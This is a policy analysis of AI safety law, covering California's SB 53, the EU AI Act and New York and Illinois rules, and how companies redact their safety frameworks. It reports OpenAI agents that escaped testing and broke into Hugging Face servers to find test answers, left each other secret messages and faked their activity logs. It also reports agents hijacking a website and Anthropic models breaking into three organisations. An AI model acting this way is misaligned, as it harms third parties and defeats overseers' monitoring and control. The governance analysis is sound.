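The summer's incidents were the AI Office's first hard case. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal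 requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not announced a formal investigation or a fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January.

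The AI Office is small for this work. In July it had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the safety team alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

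The legal difficulty may be greater. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission has a reasonable reply, because the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model already on sale when it escaped. But if the lawyers are right, the EU's stricter law would not cover some risks that arise inside a company before a release, while California's weaker law at least requires the company to report its assessments of risks from internal use.

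## Does a legal duty to follow its own framework bind a company?

Under the three American state laws, a large developer writes its own safety rules and must obey them. The European Commission can tell a company that its rules are too weak, but a state attorney general can only enforce the rules the company wrote. California is the first state where this duty is in force, and two disputes have tested its law. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. In August, a state official said that an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had not met the threshold for a mandatory report.

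### How the duty works and how to avoid it

Suppose a framework says that outside experts will attack a new model's safeguards before release. In 2025, a company that was running late could have skipped this step and faced little more than criticism. Now it would be breaking a California law, SB 53. When SB 53 was still a bill, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explained that large developers would "have to actually follow those safety policies".

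The duty may have most of its effect inside companies. An employee who objects to skipping a test that the company's framework requires can say that skipping it would be illegal, and the company's lawyers have a reason to agree. The company also can't abandon a promise as quietly, because it must publish a justification for any material change to the framework.

But the company can still amend its framework whenever it likes. SB 53 has no waiting period, so a company could drop a promise of outside testing on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later. It could also promise little from the start. Before the bill passed, California State Assembly staff noted that it only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

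A less obvious exception covers government work. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a contract required a version of a model without a safeguard the developer had promised in its framework, the contract would prevail.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that SB 53 provides merely "disclosure of intentions". It rates the law against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and finds at most partial alignment with each. Some of these principles, such as the handling of training data, have little to do with the legislature's aims. The conclusion is also slightly overstated, since a company must carry out the intentions it puts in its framework. But the paper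 is right that California has almost no say in what those intentions are.

To punish a breach, the attorney general has to show that the framework required something, that the requirement applied to the model in question, and that the company didn't meet it. The first two are easier to prove if the company wrote its framework clearly. The company holds most of the evidence for the third, and SB 53 gives the state no right to inspect that evidence.

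### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

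OpenAI tested whether models could solve professional-level hacking puzzles, exploit real flaws in web applications, and work their way through a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI said that good results on these tests were necessary but not sufficient to show that a model had High capability. The company was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had this capability but could not rule it out, so it applied safeguards as a precaution.

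The dispute was over which safeguards OpenAI had to apply. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework requires special protections for models with high cybersecurity risk. These protections are meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and are separate from the safeguards that stop criminals from using the model to hack. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misbehaviour.

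OpenAI replied that the framework requires these protections only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. In his view, OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

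OpenAI's reading is sensible in that a model that can hack but soon loses track of its goal is less likely to do serious damage on its own initiative. But if OpenAI meant this when it wrote the framework, it could have said so there, and a clarification issued with the release looks like an amendment.

The evidence on autonomy was also weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as suited to "long-running tasks" and capable of "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". Working for a long time on someone else's code may not be what the framework means by autonomy, but the two are similar enough that OpenAI should explain how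 they differ.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty in opposite ways. It could not rule out that the model was High for hacking, so it assumed it was High. It could not properly measure autonomy either, but it assumed the model lacked that ability, which meant it did not have to apply the extra protections.

SB 53's good-faith defence covers misleading statements but not breaches of the framework itself. If OpenAI honestly misread its framework, that would still be a violation, although the penalty might be lower. A critic could also call the card's introduction misleading, because OpenAI writes there that it is "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI could answer that it explains in the card which safeguards it thought were necessary.

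A court would also have to decide whether to interpret an unclear framework in the company's favour. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they are reluctant to penalise someone for breaking a rule without fair warning of what it required. OpenAI would have trouble claiming that it lacked fair warning of a rule it wrote itself. If courts accepted that argument, companies would face less legal risk if their frameworks were unclear.

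Nolan reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, so The Midas Project could not take its complaint to court. The group could have made the same comparison between framework and system card a year earlier, since OpenAI was already publishing both. SB 53 added the threat of a fine and the accusation of having broken the law, and OpenAI took that seriously enough to defend its reading in public within days.

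### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), records no reasons for this conclusion. The law has four definitions of a critical safety incident, and three clearly don't fit this one.

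The first covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents were searching another company's servers for the answers to a test, and nobody has reported an injury. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader definition that also includes damage to property, but companies don't have to report incidents on that basis.

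The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The attack was of a kind the law lists, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it was far too small to reach the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a victim's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

The third definition, loss of control of a model, also requires a death or an injury. Most people would describe what happened as loss of control. OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, said that the phrase had both technical and legal meanings and that he could not yet say how the law would classify the incident.

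The fourth definition is the only one that requires no harm. It applies when a model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

There is good evidence of deception. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR's investigation found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack, which is not obviously the same as testing whether they will deceive the company running the test.

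It is less clear whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to do well on a test. It could also argue that the techniques were within reach of most skilled hackers, according to a news report quoted in the California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). But the same news report says the agents found weaknesses much faster than any human could. They also carried on for days without OpenAI noticing. If agents can hide an attack of this size from their developer, they could plausibly hide a worse one.

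The attack therefore arguably met the fourth definition, and officials may not have given that definition much thought. The background paper describes reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits deception. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also mentioned only deaths, injuries and damage at the hearing. In Snow's defence, METR did not publish its findings until late August. The emergency office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company, which is true but does not explain why this one wasn't reportable.

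Anthropic's incidents were more clearly outside SB 53's scope. Its witness, Kyla Guru, said a contractor had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems while believing they were still in an exercise. Nobody was hurt, and on her account the models were not trying to deceive Anthropic. One of the models was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about non-frontier models.

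Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of these incidents from "voluntary public disclosure". When Bauer-Kahan asked whether anyone had filed a report through the state's portal, he spoke of working with OpenAI and Anthropic and gave no number. Members of the public can also submit incident reports there, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so Hugging Face could have sent one. But Cal OES has to review only the reports that come from developers.

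Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own, in a way no user had requested, and demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was injured. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had risen, but it would have found it harder to dismiss the whole question.

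### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). A year earlier, it had urged the state to avoid duplicating European and federal rules (OpenAI, 2025). It still wanted harmonised rules, but now added that "harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place", according to CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*.

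OpenAI proposed two changes. The first would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The second would require developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around the developer's internal controls.

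The duty to monitor is the more important of the two. OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. Better monitoring might have let OpenAI detect it first, but no reporting rule could have. The proposal also departs from the basic approach of SB 53, because the state would impose duties on developers whether or not their frameworks included them. OpenAI could have bound itself by writing the same duty into its own framework. It asked instead for a law, which would also bind its rivals, and some critics see that as the purpose.

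OpenAI's definition is fairly narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it may not cover a case in May, reported by Reuters and cited by Mission Local, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Agents can hijack a website without touching confidential information. The definition would also exclude an attack by agents on the developer's own computers, because no third party is involved, though OpenAI's second proposal might help to prevent one. Monitoring would do little for the public unless companies had to report what they found, so a good amendment would also change the definition of a reportable incident.

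The request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. In September, Newsom's office answered criticism of his veto by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's required yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It can lead to recommendations about which developers the law should cover, but not about which incidents developers must report. Snow told legislators that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with them if the thresholds needed to change.

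An earlier version of the bill would have made updating easier. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener said he had removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations and given the Department of Technology the job of recommending changes for the legislature to make. New York's frontier AI office, by contrast, may consider new reporting duties without waiting for a new statute.

### Two documents, one of them binding

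OpenAI and Anthropic each have a well-known voluntary policy and a separate document for regulators. The Codex dispute concerned OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. If the same dispute arose now, OpenAI could argue that only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under California law. Its duty would then depend on what that document requires for a model that might misbehave.

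On some points, the law has made OpenAI and Anthropic commit to more than they had volunteered. OpenAI's biology thresholds are the same in its voluntary and regulatory documents, so they now have legal force, and the regulatory document also covers smaller disasters. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, covers weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as cyberattacks, for which its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold.

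The risk is greater for promises about when to stop. Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay, which applies if the company has a clear lead in automating AI research, is in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes this policy as voluntary and keeps it separate from its compliance framework so that it can differ from what regulators require. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic can break it without violating the compliance framework.

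A company can have good reasons for keeping two documents. Statutes have their own definitions, and a company that answers to several regulators needs a text that satisfies all of them. A voluntary policy can also include ambitious goals that the company might miss. If the company could be fined for missing any of them, lawyers would advise leaving most of them out. Anthropic's policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that the company says it can't follow alone, and these would make little sense as legal duties.

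The separation may not be complete, however. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework both fit that definition, so the attorney general could argue that each company has two frameworks and must obey both. The companies would reply that the law requires one framework covering ten topics, and that they have said which document it is. Their argument is probably stronger, because otherwise any safety policy a developer published would become binding.

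The ban on misleading statements is broader, covering anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy, a blog post or an interview. If Anthropic claimed in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it ran a certain test every month and it didn't, the claim could violate SB 53 no matter what the compliance framework said. But a promise is not false just because the company later changes its mind. SB 53 therefore gives the public some assurance about what companies say they are doing now, but much less about what they promise in their voluntary policies to do in a crisis.

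### What a violation costs

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for a "large" developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day. The table compares the penalty with the revenue of larger companies and with the maximum fine under the EU AI Act.

| Yearly revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|
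| $500 million | 17.5 hours | €15 million |
| $5 billion | 1 hour 45 minutes | $150 million |
| $50 billion | 10.5 minutes | $1.5 billion |

Keeping a promise can cost much more than this. Suppose the smallest of these companies has promised a test that would delay a new model by 30 days, and the delay would cost it a tenth of its revenue for that period, or about $4.1 million. If it skipped the test, it would risk a fine of at most $1 million. With a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined the maximum, its expected fine would be $250,000, about a sixteenth of the lost sales. The comparison is rough, because revenue is not profit and some customers would buy later. But the fine would have to be many times larger to make skipping the test more expensive than running it, if the fine were the only penalty.

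The total could be higher if a court counted several violations. SB 53 does not specify whether a safeguard missing for 60 days counts as one violation or 60. Nolan suggests that penalties could run into the millions, depending on how serious the breach is and how long it lasts. Even 60 maximum penalties would total $60 million, a lot for the smallest company in the table but about ten hours' revenue for the largest.

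Companies also have reasons besides legal penalties to act responsibly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, and described its new protections for training and testing as "substantial engineering work", according to Fortune (2026). No SB 53 penalty forced it to do this. OpenAI was facing questions from Congress, possible lawsuits, and demands for answers from a coalition of 15 states, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. It also had an obvious interest in keeping its own agents under control.

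SB 53 could make some of those lawsuits easier to win. In California, breaking an internal rule does not by itself prove negligence, but breaking a statute can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, an injured person could argue that a developer that broke its framework also broke the statute. Courts have not settled whether this argument works. If it does, the damages after a serious accident could be far larger than the state's penalty, though victims would still have to prove that the breach caused their injuries.

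These pressures work best on companies that depend on public trust. A developer with loyal customers, little interest in government contracts and a reputation for ignoring critics might reasonably decide that it can afford the fine for breaking its framework.

### The incentive to promise less

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking any precise promise in its framework, while a vague promise carries little risk of a fine. Companies get no credit for promising more. A company that promises outside testing of every model and misses one has committed a violation, which it would have avoided by promising no outside testing at all.

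SB 53 protects commitments that companies have already made, because a company that drops an important one must publish its reason. A company doesn't have to explain leaving a commitment out from the beginning, so the law is better at preserving old commitments than at encouraging new ones. This is a problem because new dangers keep appearing. A framework written in 2025 might not cover hundreds of agents coordinating through a hidden message board, and the company's lawyers would have a reason to keep any new section on the subject general.

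It is hard to tell how much this has happened. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping its promise to pause had nothing to do with legal liability. Companies also face pressure in the other direction. Those that sign the EU Code need a framework that satisfies the AI Office, and New York will require frameworks to describe companies' practices "in detail".

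### Which failures the duty catches

The duty is most useful when a company skips a specific step it promised to take and leaves evidence of the omission. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and anyone could see that it was missing. Other examples would be missing a published testing interval or falsely claiming to have used outside evaluators. Such failures are fairly common, and most are cheap to avoid, so even a modest fine may be enough to deter them.

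If a company's failure to follow its framework is hidden, the duty can't be enforced until someone reveals it. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but relies on older laws. Outsiders still can't judge that accusation well. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had access to OpenAI's records, agreed at the company's request not to investigate how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. They also examined only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers learned much more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI had followed its rules.

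The duty does not strengthen a framework that is too weak. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. But even full compliance might not have prevented the attack. If OpenAI's framework allowed it to test models with reduced safeguards and without constant monitoring, OpenAI could have followed the framework and still lost control of its agents.

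## What must be published, what may be redacted, and does publication weaken security?

Outsiders can hold a company to its framework only if they can read it, and all three state laws let companies withhold parts of it. Banning redaction would be reckless, since some passages would help criminals or spies. But the company chooses what to cut, and the passages that would help an attacker would often embarrass the company too.

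### What a company may cut

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, lets developers redact their frameworks and transparency reports when "necessary" to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Developers must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version and keep the redacted information for five years.

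A company has to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for the redaction allows. If it cuts a sentence about a security weakness, an accurate description of the cut would point attackers to the weakness, so the company can honestly keep the description vague. Readers would still learn that something was missing and could ask about it.

Trade secrecy is the easiest ground for redaction to apply too broadly, because nearly every detail of how a company tests its models could interest a rival. A California State Senate press release on the bill described redaction as normal, saying that companies would disclose their protocols "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 doesn't require developers to weigh commercial sensitivity against public benefit, so they can redact a genuine trade secret however much the public needs to know it.

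### Who can read the full text

Two earlier bills would have let officials see more of a developer's safety protocol than the public. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a developer would have published a redacted protocol and shown the attorney general the unredacted version on request. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, had a similar rule. The enacted laws dropped this rule.

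| Law or bill | Grounds for redaction | How long the company keeps the full framework | Officials' access to the full framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information | While the model is available, plus five years | Attorney general, on request |
| RAISE Act, original | The same, plus the privacy of employees and customers | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Attorney general and homeland security division, on request, except what federal law protects |
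| SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Five years | No provision |
| RAISE Act, amended | Same as SB 53 | Five years | No provision, but the new office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Five years | No provision, though the yearly auditor sees everything |

On paper, SB 53 has a stricter standard for redactions than SB 1047, which allowed those that were merely "reasonably necessary". But an attorney general who can't see the missing text will struggle to prove that a company didn't need to cut it. Both earlier bills would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, whereas SB 53 only requires them to keep what they redact.

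New York removed another protection when it rewrote its law. The original act barred companies from knowingly making materially misleading "omissions" in their published documents, which could have covered a redaction that hid a serious weakness. The New York State Senate's amending bill bans only misleading statements. The state could still recover some of the lost access if its frontier AI office required companies to submit their full frameworks. The office would need to handle them carefully, because the act's exemption from the state's public records law covers incident reports and summaries of internal risks but doesn't mention frameworks. Companies would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

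The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires a company to send the state a redacted copy of each audit report. The company must also give the state access on request to the report "with redactions", which the state would already have. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests. The drafters apparently expected officials to have the full report sometimes, but they didn't give officials a right to it.

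Some documents go to officials but never to the public. California exempts critical safety incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and employee reports from its Public Records Act. The legislature reasoned that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a "specific need to know" may see the summaries of risks from internal use.

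California expressly lets its officials share incident and employee reports with the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't mention sharing the summaries of internal risks. New York lets its office share both incident reports and summaries. The difference could matter a good deal, because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much better placed than a state emergency office to understand a technical risk assessment. According to CSIS, the center has testing agreements with five leading developers.

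### Challenging an excessive redaction

Suppose a company blacked out its whole section on capability thresholds and cited trade secrets. A researcher who thought this excessive could complain to California's attorney general but could not sue. A public records request would also fail, because the state doesn't have the redacted text.

The attorney general could argue that the company had not published the "compliant document" that the law requires. To find out what was missing, he would need to open an investigation and issue a subpoena. That can be slow, as his dispute with OpenAI over the Hugging Face subpoenas suggests. He might also hear from an employee, since SB 53 protects risk staff who report a violation.

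Federal freedom of information law gives outsiders much more power over government secrets, because anyone whose request an agency refuses can sue. The agency must then justify what it withheld, and the judge can read the documents in private. The simplest improvement to SB 53 would be to restore the attorney general's right to read the full framework on request. This would add little work for companies, since they already have to keep the text.

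### What helps the public and what helps an attacker

The contents of a framework differ greatly in how much they would help someone planning an attack.

| Content | Value to the public | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | High | Very low |
| Overall test results | High | Low |
| Test questions and answers | Low, except to experts | High for some subjects |
| General design of safeguards | High | Low |
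| Known weaknesses | High | High until the company fixes them |
| Protection of model weights | Moderate | Low in outline, high in detail |

Companies have almost no security reason to hide a threshold. A terrorist gains nothing from reading OpenAI's definition of a High biological capability. But if OpenAI hid it, nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had applied its own rule.

Overall scores are only slightly more sensitive. An attacker could learn from GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model is good at troubleshooting virology experiments, but he would still have to get past the safeguards to use that skill. The test questions are more sensitive than the scores, because in biology a question with its answer can amount to instruction. Publishing them also spoils the test for later models, which may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face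 in search of test answers, so a company also has to consider that its own models may read what it publishes.

It makes sense for companies to publish the design of their safeguards but redact the settings. Disclosing that a classifier exists reveals little, because a user whose request it blocks can already guess that. Disclosing how many suspicious requests will get an account suspended mostly helps people who want to stay below that number.

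The hardest question is whether to publish known weaknesses. OpenAI's internal report on the safeguards for a High-capability model would show an attacker the easiest way around them. The company has to defend every route because an attacker needs only one, and it can't take back what it has published.

Secrecy can also weaken security, because it lets poor safeguards survive. In May 2025, critics could see that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard because the change was in a public footnote. The Midas Project could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published both its rule about autonomy and the system card. If OpenAI had redacted the rule, it would have faced no pressure to explain itself. Other developers also learn from published safeguards, which helps everyone if the safeguards are good.

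Security engineers have a related principle, set out by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this standard, if describing a safeguard in general terms is enough to defeat it, the company needs a better safeguard. But the principle doesn't require a company to publish everything. Hiding the details can still slow an attacker down, and the key has to stay secret.

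### The experience of software security

Software companies have argued for decades about whether publishing security flaws makes software less secure. If a researcher reports a flaw only to the company that made the software, the company may ignore it. But publishing the flaw also reveals it to criminals. The usual compromise is to tell the company first and publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

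The threat of publication pushes companies to fix software flaws. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that companies were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. But publication also lets attackers try to exploit the flaw before users install the fix.

The same approach has had some success in AI. In February 2025, after publishing the design of its new classifiers, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic learned how they did it. A real attacker would not have reported the weaknesses, but Anthropic found them sooner than it would have if it had kept the design secret.

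The comparison with software has limits. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, argued in 2020 that disclosure works unusually well for software because companies can often fix a flaw quickly and send the fix to every user. An AI developer can retrain a classifier, but it can't always stop people from tricking the model in a slightly different way, and it can't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded or stolen. If a published test result revealed a new way to make a pathogen, a software update wouldn't protect people from it.

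AI has also shortened the time defenders have. When a model can find flaws and write working attacks on them by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos could, even a brief hint may be enough for an attacker to find a flaw. A 90-day deadline made more sense when finding and using a flaw took skilled people weeks.

So experience with software supports publishing designs, results and weaknesses the company has fixed. It gives much less support to publishing weaknesses the company can't fix, which are more common in AI than in software.

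### One paragraph in three versions

The invented paragraph below, about protecting model weights, shows how much depends on the way a company withholds information. The controls it describes are realistic. Anthropic, for example, said publicly in May 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full | "We keep our unreleased model, which takes up 2,000 gigabytes, on an encrypted network. Opening it requires approval from two of nine engineers. No more than 40 gigabytes a day can leave the network, so stealing the model would take at least 50 days. This limit does not yet cover our backup site." |
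| Redacted | "We keep our unreleased model, which takes up [redacted], on an encrypted network. Opening it requires approval from two of [redacted] engineers. No more than [redacted] a day can leave the network, so stealing the model would take at least 50 days. [One sentence redacted to protect cybersecurity.]" |
| Summarised | "We protect unreleased models with encryption, two-person approval and limits on outgoing data." |

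An official who read the full version would see that the 50 days mean little, because a thief could copy the model from the backup site. The official could then ask when the company would fix this. A thief who read it would also learn about the backup site, and that there are only nine engineers to bribe or deceive.

Readers of the redacted version learn what kinds of protection the company uses and that some text has been removed. But the company has redacted it badly. A thief who could estimate the model's size could divide it by 50 to get the daily limit. Worse, because the company removed the sentence about the backup site but kept the 50-day figure, the public would wrongly believe that a theft must take at least 50 days. That could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, even though the company had a good reason for every cut. It should have removed the figure too, or said that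 it applied only to the main network.

The summary is safe to publish and what it says is accurate, but readers can't tell that the company has left anything out. A company could also use such a summary to get around the rules on redaction, which apply only when it removes something from a document. If it writes its framework as a general summary, it has removed nothing, so it doesn't have to justify a redaction or keep the missing text. Since SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, a summary like this one might well be enough in California, though probably not in New York.

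### Giving different readers different versions

Companies could give each group of readers the information it can use safely. The public would get thresholds, overall results, the general design of safeguards, weaknesses the company has fixed, and a note of every redaction. Vetted experts would see the test materials and the full argument that a model is safe. Government officials with suitable clearance would also see how the company protects its model weights and which serious weaknesses it has not yet fixed.

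In the Seoul commitments, companies already promised to share with trusted actors what they withheld from the public. The EU's Code of Practice partly follows this approach by having companies send unredacted documents to the AI Office and publish summaries.

Officials can lose secrets, though. The US National Security Agency kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could use the flaw for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in April 2017, and a month later criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and spread to about 150 countries. In January 2024, hackers broke into a federal system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. The government found no evidence that the hackers had taken the files, but warned the companies that it was possible.

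A government archive of every leading developer's weaknesses would be an even better target for spies, and each additional regulator that kept a copy would give them another place to steal it from. Officials can reduce this danger by reading sensitive passages at the company without taking a copy, but this makes it harder to check later what the company did about them. Letting officials see documents on request, as in SB 1047, would also be safer than requiring companies to routinely submit everything.

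Relying on experts has a different weakness, which is that few people are qualified and most need the company's cooperation to do their work. GovAI explains that Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer for its most capable models only if the company itself deems its report "significantly redacted". Anthropic's trust can also ask for a review, which helps if the trustees suspect that something is missing.

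### What companies have redacted so far

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows several of these choices. Its table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell even its subject from the title. The next appendix, on model weight security, is public and lists notable controls. Anthropic published the report as part of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so SB 53's redaction rules, which apply only to documents published to comply with the law, may not apply to it.

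METR, a non-profit evaluator, has read the unredacted versions of several of Anthropic's reports. The first was a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further non-public evidence, and commented on Anthropic's redactions. An online commentary, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called this "a great way to do risk reports without leaking sensitive information" because METR had checked both the reasons for the redactions and the claims that relied on the missing evidence. METR followed the same procedure for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

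METR also examined the February report's section on AI that automates research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the report, as well as a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but considered the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It based its own conclusion partly on later evidence, including its own tests.

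This is a good argument for having expert readers, because most people who read Anthropic's conclusion could not have known that the evidence didn't support it. The redacted passages may not have been the most important part of METR's access. METR could also question the company and get answers, which a member of the public could not do even with the complete text.

Companies sometimes ask for cuts in other people's work too. METR let OpenAI review its public evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. According to Sato, who worked on the evaluation, METR then removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said that the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". Company review would be much less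 reasonable for an evaluation that the law required.

Anthropic has tried using AI to check its redactions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft risk report had misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model completed the review in 24 minutes and began it by acknowledging a conflict of interest. No human reviewer could search so much material so quickly, and the company could run the check on every report. But the check can't replace an outside reviewer, because Anthropic built the model, chose what it could see and could ignore its findings.

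No attacker is publicly known to have used a published safety framework or system card to cause serious harm. This is only weak evidence that publication is safe, since attackers rarely explain their methods and companies have so far kept the most sensitive details out of these documents. It does suggest that publishing at the current level of detail has not been dangerous, and most of what the three state laws require is no more detailed.

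### Compelled speech

A developer could also object to publication under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. xAI relied on the amendment in December 2025 when it sued California over a different law that requires AI developers to describe their training data.

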